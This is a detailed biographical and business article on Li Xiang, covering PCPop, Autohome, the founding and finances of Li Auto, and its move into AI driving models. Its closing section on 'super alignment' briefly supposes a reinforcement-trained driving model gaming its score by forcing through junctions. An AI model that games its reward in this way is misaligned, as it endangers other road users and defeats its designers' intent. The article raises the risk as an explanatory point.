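# Li Xiang: from PCPop and Autohome to Li Auto and its turn to AI

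## PCPop and Autohome, 1999 to 2015

Li Xiang, born in 1981 in Shijiazhuang in northern China, founded the carmaker Li Auto in 2015 and runs it as chairman and chief executive. He had previously built two websites, PCPop for electronics buyers and Autohome for car buyers. He now describes Li Auto as an AI company, though it became known for large family SUVs that are extended-range electric vehicles. These are driven only by electric motors but also carry a petrol engine to generate electricity, while battery electric vehicles have no engine and rely on external charging.

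When Li Xiang talks about cars and AI, he also often refers to the industry's levels of driving automation and to embodied AI. At L2, the system assists a driver who must supervise it. At L3, the car drives itself in set conditions with a human ready to take over. At L4, it drives itself within its operating area without needing a human. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine, and Li Xiang includes both self-driving cars and robots in the term.

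### PCPop

Li Xiang began with a personal website, which he made at home while still at school. His marks were poor, and he wrote on the microblog Weibo in 2019 that he had started the site "to avoid being looked down on" by teachers and relatives. *Meet ‘China’s Elon Musk’ Li Xiang*, a 2020 profile by Lin, reports that at 18 he was earning more than RMB 100,000 a year (about $14,000) from the web, over ten times what his parents earned as a schoolteacher and the director of a theatre troupe. He skipped the university entrance exam with his parents' blessing, as Tan recounts in *Tesla’s China rival, Li Auto, was founded by a millennial Chinese entrepreneur*.

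The date PCPop began depends on what counts as its start. CarNewsChina's *The Big Read* (2021) dates the business to 1999, while Tan gives 2000. Autohome's *Prospectus*, filed in December 2013 for its New York listing, gives 2000 as the founding year and 2003 as the start of commercial operation. The prospectus deserves the most weight because a company is legally liable for what it tells American investors. The 1999 date probably refers to the home-made site that preceded PCPop, in which case the RMB 100,000 would be what Li took in as a teenager working alone.

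Li Xiang rose at five to catch the morning web traffic before competitors did, and searched online for new products so that PCPop would show them first. The site covered computers, cameras, phones and similar goods, and made its money from display advertising and product listing fees. CarNewsChina dates the move from his parents' home to a Beijing office to 2002, but Li remembers it as earlier. In a July 2025 interview, reported in IT Home's *Ideal CEO Li Xiang* (2025), he said that a partner came to Shijiazhuang to fetch him in 2000 and that the two then shared a 40-square-metre flat in Beijing with a single bed.

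Li Xiang later wrote on Weibo that PCPop's growth reached a limit because he had no experience managing a growing staff. According to CarNewsChina, Autohome had the same problem in its first years, and both sites grew fast but brought in less revenue than expected.

### Autohome

Cars were his other hobby. PCPop already had a section on car electronics, and he kept adding to it until it covered the cars themselves. In 2005 the section became a PCPop channel called Autohome. CarNewsChina reports that Autohome became a separate company in 2007. The paperwork may have started earlier, since the two offshore companies that later held Autohome and PCPop, Cheerbright and China Topside, both date from June 2006.

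The site was built around a database in which each car model had its own page, with specifications, the maker's suggested price, photographs and Autohome's other material on that model. Staff editors wrote reviews from the buyer's point of view instead of relying on what manufacturers sent them. Owners argued in the forums, and dealers posted cars for sale. By September 2013 Autohome counted more than 15,000 model configurations in its library, 2.4 million new-car listings and 7.7 million registered users, and its editors were publishing about 600 articles a day. Li Xiang worked mainly on content and product development. He also had an interest in a small software firm, Beijing Cubic, which built mobile apps for Autohome in 2010 and 2011 for a total of about RMB 0.8 million. He gave up the interest in 2011.

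(Tan credits Autohome with "AI-generated content" by 2008. This looks like a slip for user-generated content, since the prospectus describes only editors and users.)

Autohome was free to read and made its money from advertising and dealer subscriptions. Carmakers, and to a lesser extent dealers, bought the advertising, usually through agencies, and paid by the day for a given position on a page. Dealers could list cars for free or pay a fixed quarterly or annual subscription for better tools to promote their stock. In 2012, advertising brought in RMB 592.6 million and dealer subscriptions RMB 139.9 million, and the company made a profit of RMB 212.9 million. Subscriptions were growing faster than advertising, and the number of subscribing dealers rose from 743 in 2010 to 9,320 in the first nine months of 2013.

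Autohome depended on advertising from the carmakers whose cars it reviewed, which created an obvious conflict of interest. In its prospectus, the company told investors that advertisers had no influence over its rankings of popular models, which it generated from user behaviour, and that it labelled sponsored articles. About 80% of the more than 80 carmakers operating in China still advertised on the site each year from 2010, and readers kept coming.

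Lin and Tan both give Autohome a market share of 90% by the end of the 2000s, without saying of what. The prospectus, citing the research firm iResearch, says the site took about 46% of the time Chinese internet users spent on car information online in the first nine months of 2013, more than four times the share of its nearest competitor. It drew 5.7 million visitors on an average day. A rising market explains only part of Autohome's growth, since carmakers and their dealers spent about 2.4 times as much on online advertising in 2012 as in 2009, while Autohome's revenue rose almost fivefold.

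### Qin Zhi, Telstra and the loss of control

Much of that growth came under another chief executive, Qin Zhi (James Zhi Qin in the filings). He had studied engineering at Tsinghua University and business at Harvard, and had worked at IBM and McKinsey before running operations at a Chinese web directory. He introduced working procedures and a sales strategy, and revenue multiplied. Both Lin and CarNewsChina say Li Xiang gave up the top job willingly because he thought Qin was better at it.

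Qin joined in 2007, became a director in 2008 and, according to the prospectus, became chief executive in 2009. Lin dates the handover to 2008, a year too early. Li Xiang served under Qin as executive vice president from 2008 until May 2013, when he became president. His official biography on the carmaker's website, Li Auto's *Xiang Li*, therefore gives the wrong start date when it calls him president of Autohome "from 1999 to June 2015", a period that begins before Autohome existed.

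Written profiles usually say that Li Xiang lost the company because the 2008 financial crisis hit advertising, carmakers defaulted on what they owed, and Autohome ran short of money and had to sell a 55% stake to Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company. Li's own recollection, in the 2025 interview, is harsher. He said that the company ran out of cash and that several small shareholders then joined forces to push out both him and Fan Zheng, another founder. Their leader was the partner with whom Li had shared the flat in Beijing. The two soon reconciled, and Li now says the attempt was reasonable from the partner's point of view. It succeeded only briefly, if at all, since Li and Fan were both still executives of Autohome in 2013.

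The accounts only partly support this story. Telstra announced the purchase on 27 June 2008, well before that autumn's banking collapse, and three days later techpartner.news, an Australian trade outlet, reported that the businesses it was buying were cash-flow positive. That report may reflect a buyer's favourable view of its purchase, but the unaudited figures in the prospectus are consistent with it. In the first half of 2008, the company that held Autohome had revenue of RMB 14.7 million and an operating profit of RMB 3.7 million, nearly all of which went to tax. PCPop's holding company earned RMB 1.6 million in the same period.

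A company can be profitable and still have no cash, because it records advertising revenue when the ad runs but may wait months for payment. The balance sheet gives Li Xiang's version some support. At the end of 2008, customers owed the enlarged group RMB 103.0 million, while it held RMB 57.5 million in cash. Demand for advertising held up, with revenue from the car sites rising in the second half of the year. Any squeeze the figures show was therefore in collecting payment.

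Telstra also took control of two rival sites at the same time, the car site Che168 and the electronics site IT168, and merged them with Li Xiang's two sites under a new Cayman Islands company, later named Autohome Inc. The rival sites' parent company, Norstar, was more profitable than Li Xiang's business. Telstra received 550,000 of the new company's million shares, and the founders of both businesses and their earlier investors divided the remaining 45%. ChannelNews, in *Legal Case Pending As Telstra Banks $1.8bn Profit On Autohome*, gives the price as $76 million, which would value the whole group at around $138 million.

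In June 2011 Autohome moved its electronics sites, including PCPop, into a separate company, Sequel Media, and distributed the shares to its own shareholders so that it could concentrate on cars. Tan says PCPop was sold off because its founder could take it no further. This account omits the three years in between, and Li Xiang was still on Sequel Media's board at the end of 2013.

By then Autohome was ready to list in New York. It sold 7.82 million shares at $17 each on 10 December 2013, a price that valued the company at about $1.63 billion before the new money came in, as Telstra noted in *Autohome Inc. initial public offer process* (2013). That was more than ten times the value implied by the 2008 deal, and without the electronics sites. Telstra, which had gone on buying, sold nothing. The prospectus gives these holdings:

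| Shareholder | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Telstra | 71.5% | 66.2% |
| Orchid Asia (investment funds) | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Li Xiang | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Qin Zhi | 3.2% | 3.0% |

At the offer price, Li Xiang's 5,066,483 shares were worth about $86 million, but they gave him very little say in the company. Telstra could appoint a majority of the board, and the company's articles protected its control against dilution. If its holding fell below 51% but stayed at 39.3% or more, its shares would gain enough extra votes to keep its voting power at 51%. Founders often use special share classes like this to stay in charge after a listing, but Autohome's protected the outside owner. Li Xiang would later make sure that he held the controlling votes at Li Auto.

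Li Xiang's actual stake in Autohome was 4.9%, although the prospectus also names him as the owner of 68% of each of three Chinese companies through which Autohome did business. Fan held 24% of each and Qin 8%. Chinese law restricted foreign ownership of internet and advertising firms, so Chinese citizens held these shares in name. Contracts gave Autohome the votes, substantially all the profits, and an option to buy the shares at the lowest price the law allowed.

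### NIO and the departure from Autohome

In 2014 Li Xiang received one of the first Tesla Model S cars delivered to Chinese customers, at an event that Elon Musk attended. He had already been thinking about electric vehicles, and according to CarNewsChina, the Tesla persuaded him that somebody could make a good one. The same year another internet entrepreneur, Li Bin, asked him to co-found NIO, a maker of premium battery electric cars. NIO's *Amendment No.3 to Draft Registration Statement* (2018) dates the company's founding to November 2014.

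He considered it but said no, because after talking to Li Bin he expected the two of them to disagree about what kind of electric car to build. The fear was reasonable, since he later put petrol engines in his own. He did invest in NIO. Lin puts the sum at $15 million, while CarNewsChina says only that it was a few million dollars of his own money. According to his Li Auto biography, he sat on NIO's board from May 2015 to September 2018, the month for which NIO (2018) had scheduled its first day of trading in New York. He was building up his own electric-car company during this time.

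Li Xiang stepped down as president of Autohome in June 2015. The company was doing well, with revenue up 62.4% that year to RMB 3.5 billion (Autohome, 2016). He remained a director for another fifteen months, during a fight over the company's ownership. Telstra had agreed to sell control to the Chinese insurer Ping An. Qin, who led a higher rival bid, tried and failed to stop the sale in a Cayman Islands court, and the company replaced him as chief executive. Li Xiang and Qin both resigned from the board on 30 September 2016, as Autohome announced that October.

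## Founding Li Auto and reaching profit, 2015 to 2024

Li Xiang started Li Auto in Beijing in April 2015, two months before he stepped down as president of Autohome. The company was first called CHJ, or Chehejia, and became Li Auto in July 2020, the month it listed on Nasdaq. In its early years it worked on a small, slow electric car and a large family SUV.

### The small car

The small car belonged to a class of four-wheelers with a top speed of around 25 miles (40 km) per hour. In 2017 Li Auto agreed to supply it to two rental operators, Clem in France and Scoot Networks in San Francisco. According to *Electric-Car Startup Shifts Gears to SUVs* (Mo, 2018), the company hoped to use the deals as trials for similar services in China. But China had not legalised such cars, although many were already on its streets. By April 2018 Li Auto had given up the project after two years of work, citing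 regulatory hurdles, and was ending the rental service in Paris and San Francisco.

Li Auto's prospectus of July 2020 dates the decision to the first quarter of 2018 and attributes it to a change in business and product strategy, without mentioning regulation. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that cannot legally sell a car in its home market has good reason to change its strategy. Li Auto wrote off RMB 292.8 million of factory equipment, intellectual property and other assets. Including running costs, the abandoned business lost RMB 367.0 million in 2018, about a quarter of the group's total loss. Its revenue that year was only RMB 8.4 million, but the project had ended by the spring, so the figure is weak evidence about demand for the car.

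To sell the SUV, Li Auto also had to meet China's licensing rules for car manufacturers. In December 2018 it agreed to buy Chongqing Lifan Automobile, whose parent had already moved out the factories, equipment, car designs and employees. The most valuable asset left was presumably the permit to manufacture cars. At the end of 2018 Li Auto owed RMB 650 million for the company, more than twice what it had written off on the small car. It sold the company a year later, after setting up its own Chongqing subsidiary.

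### The Li ONE and its range extender

Li Auto approved the SUV project that became the Li ONE in 2016. *理想汽车2023春季媒体沟通会* (2023), a transcript of a Li Auto press briefing, sets out the reasoning. The speaker must be Li Xiang, since he mentions his time as a NIO director. He said that electric cars faced only two real problems, difficult charging and expensive batteries. He judged charging by whether an electric car could fully replace a petrol one, because he thought buyers had no duty to accept a less convenient car. He praised NIO's stations, which swap empty batteries for full ones, as nearly as convenient as refuelling. For his own company, he chose to put a petrol engine in the car.

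Two electric motors drive the Li ONE, one of 100 kilowatts at the front and one of 140 at the rear. Its 40.5-kilowatt-hour battery takes it 180 km on a charge, and a 1.2-litre turbocharged engine with a 45-litre fuel tank turns a 100-kilowatt generator. Because the engine only generates electricity, it can run at efficient speeds however fast the car is going. The generator produces less than half the power the two motors can use together, so the battery has to supply the rest when the driver accelerates hard.

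Li Auto gave the total range as 800 km. This is consistent with its other figures, since at 6.8 litres per 100 km a full tank adds about 660 km to the battery's 180 km. All these numbers come from the New European Driving Cycle, a lenient laboratory test, so drivers would have got less range on the road.

A small battery made the car much cheaper to build. According to the prospectus, lithium-ion batteries cost about $166 per kilowatt-hour in 2019, so the Li ONE's pack would have cost around $6,700. To cover 800 km on battery power alone, the same car would need a pack of about 180 kilowatt-hours, costing nearly $30,000. That comparison overstates the saving, because makers of battery cars settled for shorter ranges. Even so, Li Auto estimated that the battery, motor and controller of a large battery electric SUV could add 30% to 35% to the cost of parts compared with a petrol one. Carmakers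 also offset the weight of a big battery with expensive aluminium in the body and suspension, and the Li ONE needed less of it. Li Auto told investors that the car's parts cost about as much as those of a petrol SUV.

The engine also made the car usable for people who had nowhere to charge. Fewer than 25% of families in China's largest cities had a parking space suitable for a home charger at the end of 2019, compared with over 70% of families in the United States. There were 17.7 electric and plug-in cars on the road for every public fast charger. These figures come from a research firm that Li Auto had commissioned and support its case for the range extender. They also imply that many owners would rarely plug in and would run their electric motors mostly on petrol.

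Regulation had stopped the small car but mostly favoured the Li ONE. Chinese investment rules classed extended-range cars as battery electric and plug-in hybrids as petrol cars. Buyers could get the licence plates reserved for new energy vehicles, the official category for battery electric, extended-range and plug-in hybrid cars. These plates exempted them from traffic restrictions in several cities, though not in Beijing. From July 2020, however, the government limited purchase subsidies to cars priced at RMB 300,000 or less, and the Li ONE cost RMB 328,000 (about $46,000).

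For that price, buyers got a six-seat car with all the equipment included, as Li Auto offered only one version. The company sold the car through its own shops. Li Xiang had earned part of his first fortune from dealers' subscriptions to Autohome, but he now told investors that selling without dealers was more efficient.

Li Auto began volume production in November 2019 at its factory in Changzhou, in eastern China, and delivered the first cars to customers in December. Covid closed the factory the following February, but by the end of June 2020 the company had delivered more than 10,400 cars. It lost RMB 2.44 billion in 2019 and another RMB 152 million in the first half of 2020, but in the second quarter its gross margin rose from 8.0% to 13.3% and its operations brought in more cash than they used.

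Some in the industry have never accepted the range extender as advanced technology. Li Xiang was still defending it in June 2026, arguing that a technology's value to users matters more than the technical route, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto's Li Xiang* (2026).

### Two listings and control of the votes

By the end of 2019 Li Auto had raised about RMB 10.1 billion from private investors in eight rounds, and on 1 July 2020 it raised another $550 million. It priced its Nasdaq offering on 30 July, selling 95 million American depositary shares, each representing two ordinary shares, at $11.50 each for $1.09 billion. Existing shareholders also bought $380 million of stock privately at the same price. An affiliate of the delivery company Meituan bought $300 million, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance bought $30 million, a company linked to Wang Xing, Meituan's founder and a Li Auto director,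 bought $30 million, and one other investor bought the remaining $20 million. Li Auto (2020) announced that the offering and private sale together raised $1.47 billion before expenses. The offer price valued the company at about $9.6 billion.

In the prospectus, Li Auto called itself "an innovator in China's new energy vehicle market". It planned to spend the money it raised on factories, new models and general needs. Every Li ONE came with Level 2 (L2) driver assistance, developed with suppliers such as Bosch, and the company named L4 as an eventual goal. Driver assistance was one part of a plan that was mainly about selling more SUVs.

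Li Xiang kept control through a second class of shares, all of which he held. Each carried ten votes, while everybody else's carried one. The position after the offering and the private sales was:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Share of equity | Votes each | Total votes (millions) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (other investors) | 1,316.9 | 78.7% | 1 | 1,316.9 | 27.0% |
| B (Li Xiang) | 355.8 | 21.3% | 10 | 3,558.1 | 73.0% |
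| Total | 1,672.7 | 100% | | 4,875.0 | 100% |

Just before the offering, only 240 million shares carried ten votes each. If the other 115.8 million had stayed at one vote each, Li Xiang would still have had about 66% of the votes. With ten votes a share, he could sell more than half his holding and still outvote all the other shareholders combined, as long as he kept just over one-eleventh of the company, or 9.1%. Li Auto's share structure protected his control, as Autohome's had protected Telstra's.

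Li Auto, already listed on Nasdaq, also listed in Hong Kong on 12 August 2021. The company sold 100 million ordinary shares at HK$118 each, for a total of HK$11.8 billion, or about $1.52 billion, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2021). NBC Philadelphia reported HK$11.6 billion, probably after expenses, since the company expected to keep about HK$116 from each share sold to the Hong Kong public. The price per share was more than two and a half times that of the Nasdaq offering a year earlier.

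Li Auto already had access to American investors, but Chinese companies listed in New York feared that the United States might delist them. Lee and Yiu explained in *Chinese Tesla rival Li Auto will aim to raise US$1.5 billion* that a Hong Kong listing was a hedge against this. Investors showed little excitement, and the shares closed the first day at HK$117, according to TechNode's *Li Auto shares dip on first trading day in Hong Kong* (2021). The company now described itself simply as an "automaker" of new energy vehicles, and it still had only one model on sale.

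### The L series and the first annual profit

The Li ONE was China's best-selling new energy SUV in 2020. In May 2021, Li Auto released an updated version for RMB 338,000 with a stated range of 1,080 km. Monthly deliveries passed 10,000 that November, which Li Auto described as a first for a Chinese-brand model costing more than RMB 300,000. The company lost RMB 321 million in 2021 on revenue of RMB 27.0 billion.

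In 2022 Aito, a brand backed by the technology company Huawei, launched the M7, a direct competitor to the Li ONE. The M7 sold quickly, and according to Caixin's *Mega blunder adds to Li Auto's troubles as Huawei rivalry hots up* (2024), Li Auto had to cut the Li ONE's price and bring forward its next models. Li Auto stopped making the Li ONE that October, after about 204,000 cars, as 42how's *Launching three new cars in six months* (2022) estimated. Li Auto's *Annual Report 2022* shows a loss of RMB 2.03 billion for the year, more than six times the 2021 loss, although revenue rose by two-thirds.

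The replacements were three more extended-range SUVs. The L9 was the largest, with six seats, and the L8 was a less expensive six-seater that took over from the Li ONE. The five-seat L7 followed, officially launching in February 2023. The L9 kept the Li ONE's basic design but had a slightly bigger 44.5 kilowatt-hour battery. Li Auto gave its range as 180 km on the battery and 1,100 km in total, on an international test stricter than the one it had used for the Li ONE.

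Sales rose sharply once Li Auto had three models instead of one. The company delivered 376,030 cars in 2023, and revenue rose to RMB 123.85 billion, 2.7 times the 2022 figure. Net income was RMB 11.8 billion, or roughly RMB 31,000 a car, all of it from cars with petrol engines on board. According to *Leapmotor breaks through* (An, 2024), this was the first annual profit at any of China's new electric carmakers.

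### The MEGA

Li Auto announced these results on 26 February 2024. Four days later it launched its first battery electric vehicle, the MEGA, a large people carrier priced at RMB 559,800.

Li Xiang had predicted that the MEGA would be a hit and take buyers from Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. On 1 January he had hinted at a target of 800,000 deliveries for 2024 across all models, more than twice the 2023 figure, and the company confirmed it a month later, according to CnEVPost's *Li Auto lowers 2024 sales target* (2024). At a dinner after the launch, more than 20 Li Auto investors held a vote of confidence in the car, and nearly all raised their hands, according to KrASIA's *Dragged into a slump by its MPV flop*.

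An edited picture that made the MEGA look like a hearse spread widely online, Caixin reported, and orders fell short. CnEVPost's *Li Auto lowers Q1 guidance* (2024) cites a report of nearly 4,000 orders in the first half month. Once Li Auto had worked through the early orders, sales dropped to several hundred a month. On 21 March the company cut its forecast for first-quarter deliveries from 100,000–103,000 cars to 76,000–78,000.

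Li Xiang explained what had gone wrong in a letter to staff the same day. CnEVPost's *Li Auto CEO addresses what went wrong with Li Mega* (2024) translates the letter in full. He said a new kind of product has to prove itself with a small group of buyers, a stage he called 0 to 1, before the company can expand sales quickly, from 1 to 10. The Li ONE had already proved the range extender, so the L series could sell in large numbers from the start. Li Auto had wrongly treated the MEGA as if it were also at the 1 to 10 stage. As a result, salespeople had neglected L-series customers, and shops had no space for the L8, a main model.

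He also blamed an obsession with sales and competitors at every level of the company. "The pursuit of desire turns us into people we hate," he wrote. His statement to investors, in Li Auto's *Update on First Quarter Delivery Outlook* (2024), makes the same two points in milder language and does not mention the trouble in the shops.

The delivery figures support the part of Li Xiang's explanation that he did not give investors. Li Auto had cut its forecast by about 24,000 cars, but the factory could make only 5,000 MEGAs in March, so most of the missing sales must have been L-series cars. Neglect by the sales staff is one possible cause. Another is competition from Aito, which Li Xiang did not name and which outsold Li Auto in each of the first three months of 2024.

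His account is weaker on the MEGA itself. He discusses the pace of the launch and touches on charging, but doesn't address the car's looks or whether its price was too high. The MEGA had no engine to fall back on, so its buyers faced the charging problem that Li Xiang had designed the Li ONE to avoid. One of his remedies was to build fast-charging stations sooner in the big cities, where he now planned to concentrate MEGA sales.

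Li Auto delivered 80,400 cars in the first quarter, slightly more than its revised forecast. When someone proposed cutting prices at a managers' meeting in early April, Li Xiang was reportedly angry, though KrASIA suggests he soon had to accept the need for cuts. That spring the company returned to extended-range SUVs with the L6, a cheaper model that competed with Aito's similarly priced M5.

Li Auto delivered 500,508 cars in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. This was a third more than in 2023, but well short of the 800,000 Li Xiang had hoped for. Net income fell by about a third to RMB 8.0 billion, or roughly RMB 16,000 per car, half what it had earned per car in 2023.

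## How Li Auto became "an AI company", 2022 to 2025

Li Xiang gave an interview about AI to Zhang Xiaojun, a technology writer at Tencent News, on 25 December 2024, at the end of a year in which Li Auto's profit had fallen by a third. He said that Li Auto was an AI company and had been moving that way for longer than people realised. By his account, the company made AI a key direction in September 2022 and announced it in January 2023 because it needed to attract staff. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between those two dates, and Zhang asked whether he had been following a trend. He said he had not, but Wallstreetcn's *Li Xiang talks about "Li Auto's" latest strategy* (2024) reports that he conceded ChatGPT had hastened the announcement.

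### Dating the decision

In a letter to all staff on 28 January 2023, Li Xiang wrote that Li Auto would become the global leader in AI by 2030. 42HOW's *Li Xiang releases a company-wide message* (2023) gives the letter in full. In a similar letter in 2021, the goal had been to lead the world in smart electric vehicles.

At a press briefing in March 2023, however, Li Xiang said the company had set its 2030 AI goal back in 2015, as a fifteen-year plan, according to Li Auto's transcript. He may well have been interested in AI from the start, but the 2021 letter makes it hard to believe that this was already the plan then.

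September 2022 fits better with what Li Auto was building. The company started its own chip project in 2022, according to Gasgoo's *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'*, and set up a team that year to work on AI for the car's interior. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Research spending also rose, from RMB 1.1 billion in 2020 to RMB 4.71 billion in the first nine months of 2022, as Li Wenyao reported in *理想汽车发布全员信 亏损压力下仍寻求技术发展路径* (2023). But much of that money must have gone into the L-series cars, so the increase is weaker evidence.

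In March 2023, Li Xiang explained the turn to AI by describing Autohome's one outright product failure, selling cars online. At least 90% of that business took place offline, in storage, transport and delivery. Autohome had changed none of that work and had only added RMB 5,000 to 15,000 to the cost of each sale. He concluded that ordinary software, in which people write all the rules, cannot improve physical work. He called this software 1.0. Software 2.0 learns by watching people, and he thought it could drive cars or replace the hundreds of inspectors on a production line.

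Li Auto's cars did not yet work this way. Li Xiang told the reporters that every mass-produced car on the road still used hand-written rules to make driving decisions. In the January letter he had promised city driving software that would need no high-definition maps and would be trained end to end, with one network learning the whole task from sensor data to driving path. The rollout was to start at the end of 2023.

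Lang Xianpeng, who ran the company's self-driving research, described a less direct route in KrASIA's 2024 interview *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. In April 2023 his team was still planning to use high-definition maps, which its supplier had for only about 20 cities. When roadworks or a changed traffic light made a map wrong, the engineers had to wait for a new one. They switched to lighter maps that the cars updated themselves, reached 100 cities that December, and released a version without maps across China in July 2024. End-to-end driving was a background project, short of resources, until Li Xiang declared self-driving the core strategy at a management meeting in 2023.

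Li Xiang may have chosen AI in September 2022, but his driving team felt the effect only in 2023, and investors heard about it even later. In a June 2023 press release, Li Auto (2023) still described itself as a company that "designs, develops, manufactures, and sells premium smart electric vehicles", much as it had in its 2020 prospectus.

### The December 2024 interview

In the interview, Li Xiang said his biggest regret about Autohome was picking such a narrow field when the mobile internet was opening up so many others. He compared it to settling for one tree in a forest, and this time he wanted a much broader field.

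He said Li Auto was spending more than RMB 10 billion (about $1.37 billion) a year on research and development, nearly half of it on AI, which would be close to RMB 5 billion. A few months earlier, Lang had put the current cost of end-to-end driving at RMB 1 billion, so Li Xiang's figure must also cover much else, such as the voice assistant and perhaps the chip. Li Xiang said that if money ran short, he would cut everything else before the assistant or self-driving.

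Li ruled out robotaxis. Li Auto's mission was to create a "mobile home", and he expected L4 to make family cars cheaper and increase the number of people who wanted one. He put the probability of humanoid robots at "100%, but not now". He regards a car as the simplest kind of robot, since it has to avoid touching things and the roads it uses are standardised, and he thought a company that could not solve L4 driving should not try anything harder. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that he revived a shelved humanoid project at the end of 2024, which suggests he was less patient in private.

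Li Xiang also set out three stages on the way to AGI. They differ in who makes the decisions and who is responsible for the result.

In the first stage, AI makes a person more capable, but the person decides and remains responsible. Li's example was L3 driving, which he described as supervised. By the industry's definitions, supervised driving is L2, since an L3 driver does not have to watch the road all the time.

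In the second, a person hands over a whole task and the AI is responsible for the result. An L4 car could drive to school, recognise the owner's child and bring the child home. But a car cannot pay damages, so in practice a company or an insurer would have to take responsibility. Lang acknowledged in July 2025 that insurance and compensation after accidents were still unresolved.

Li Xiang called the third stage a "silicon-based family member" that would need no instructions. It would know the family and its friends, run the household, and preserve its owner's memories after death. He did not say who would be responsible for decisions it made on its own. He believed he and his team could build it in their lifetime.

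### Mind GPT and the top-three aim

For the household side of this plan, Li Auto had a voice assistant, Lixiang Tongxue, which runs on the company's own language model, Mind GPT. The company showed the model at a June 2023 event, according to Yicai Global's *Li Auto to launch its first battery EV model by year end* (2023). Li Xiang said many owners' children first experienced AI by talking to the assistant, which helped them draw or discuss homework. He wanted the same assistant on phones, computers and glasses, and its model to rank among China's top three.

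The published evidence did not show that Mind GPT was close to Li Xiang's aim. Sensi Tech Hub's *China’s Tesla rival Li Auto wants to expand* reports that the latest ranking at the time from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking platform, listed more than 40 models but not Mind GPT. The top four came from Zhipu AI, SenseTime, Oppo and Alibaba. Mind GPT may not have been tested, so its absence does not prove that it was weak.

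Usage figures do not help much either. *Mind GPT*, published by the market research seller ASDReports, puts the model's usage at 120 million requests a day from more than 500,000 cars in January 2025. That is up to 240 requests per car per day. People are unlikely to talk to their cars that often, so the total probably includes requests that the software makes by itself.

By May 2025 Li Xiang was describing a different role for Li Auto. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released powerful language models that anyone could use, and he now planned to build on such models, which was more realistic for a carmaker than competing with Alibaba on language models. Li Fusheng's *Long road to go until AI passes its driving test* (2025) covers an interview in which Li Xiang compared DeepSeek to Linux and said that Li Auto wanted to make "the Android of smart driving". Li Auto would supply what DeepSeek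 could not, because nobody else was going to collect 3D driving data for it or fit the model to the chips in its cars. Li Xiang also promised to open-source the company's car operating system, partly in return for what DeepSeek had shared.

In the same interview he said that AI starts as a source of information, becomes an assistant, and finally does the work itself. He thought most products were still at the information stage. "AI is improving fast, but my working hours haven't shortened," he said. His test for AI was whether an agent could replace a person in demanding professional work. Li Auto's own driving software did not pass that test, because a driver still had to watch it.

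### From two driving models to one

Li Auto announced the end-to-end system in July 2024, along with a second model to help it. Lang's team took the idea of using two models from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate.

The fast model had a little over 300 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It used sensor data to plan the car's path more than ten times a second. The slow model was a vision-language model, which can interpret images and reason about them in words. With 2.2 billion parameters, it took about 300 milliseconds to produce each answer. Its answers helped guide the fast model in confusing places, such as a potholed or freshly surfaced road.

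The engineers no longer wrote most of the driving rules. The version with maps had about 2 million lines of code, while the end-to-end version had about 200,000, some of which blocked extreme actions such as wrenching the wheel round. Everything else depended on examples of owners' driving, and Li Auto judged that only 3% of its 800,000 owners, or about 24,000 people, drove well enough to learn from.

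A third model, which Li Auto called a world model, tested the driving software in simulated traffic that it generated from real recordings. When a driver had to take over, the model created similar situations, and a new version of the software had to handle those and pass a wider set of tests before release. By March 2025 the two driving models were in more than 400,000 cars, according to NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), the summary of a talk by Li Auto's head of self-driving technology.

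Lang had called the pairing the ideal way to use AI in the real world. A year later he said it fell short because the fast model only imitated, like a monkey that has learned to drive for bananas, and often failed to understand the slow model's advice. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports his criticism and describes the replacement, a single VLA. The new model interprets the road, reasons about it in language, chooses the car's path and determines when a situation needs slower reasoning. A driver can tell it to pull over or move forward 50 metres.

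Li Xiang likened the three generations of software to insects, mammals and humans. Rule-based software reacts like an insect, the end-to-end system learns by imitation like a trained mammal, and the VLA is supposed to understand what it is doing, as a human does. When Li Auto presented the VLA in March 2025, he compared its importance to that of the iPhone 4, according to EVMagz. The previous December, he had said that carmakers would reach their iPhone 4 stage only with L4.

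Training the VLA takes three steps, which Li Xiang compared to the way a person learns to drive:

1. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge about the physical world and traffic, as people do before they ever sit behind a wheel.
2. In post-training, it learns to turn what it sees and understands into driving actions by copying human drivers. This is the equivalent of driving school.
3. In reinforcement learning, it practises by itself and receives higher scores for better driving, much as a new driver improves on the road.

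Most of the practice takes place in simulation. Recordings of human driving mostly show ordinary commutes in good weather, so the world model generates more of the rare dangerous moments. It can add fog, darkness or a badly driven car to a recording of a motorway toll gate.

Simulation also made testing far cheaper. In 2023 Li Auto drove real cars 1.57 million km to test its software, at RMB 18 per km, or about RMB 28 million. In the first half of 2025 it tested for 40 million km, all but 20,000 km of that in simulation, at RMB 0.5 per km, or about RMB 20 million. Lang said the simulated results were as good as real ones. But if the world model simulates traffic incorrectly, the driving model can learn the same mistake and still pass its tests.

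Computing power was the main expense. Li Auto had 4.5 exaflops in 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) and 13 by July 2025. Lang had warned that no company with less than $1 billion in net profit could afford to develop self-driving. Li Auto's 2024 profit of RMB 8.0 billion was just above that.

Lang said drivers had to intervene about every 10 km at the end of the rule-based era and about every 200 km with the paired models. He hoped the VLA would reach 1,000 km within a year, but admitted that at launch it was only about as good as the best end-to-end system. He also said that owners had an accident every 600,000 km when driving themselves and every 3.5 to 4 million km with assistance. This comparison overstates the software's safety, because people use assistance most on motorways, where accidents are rarer, and the driver can correct the software's mistakes.

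### Super alignment

A car that learns from human drivers can also learn to cut in or cross solid lines. Under the old system, engineers could write rules against this. With most of the code gone, Li Auto had to train the model to behave well, which it called super alignment. *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (Wen, 2025) describes the purpose as making the end-to-end model follow traffic law, ethics and normal driving habits, so that it commits fewer violations and disturbs other cars less.

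The need grows as the model improves. A model that copies human drivers is roughly limited to their faults, but one that practises to raise a score may find new ways to do so, including some its designers would not accept, such as forcing its way through a junction because other cars will brake.

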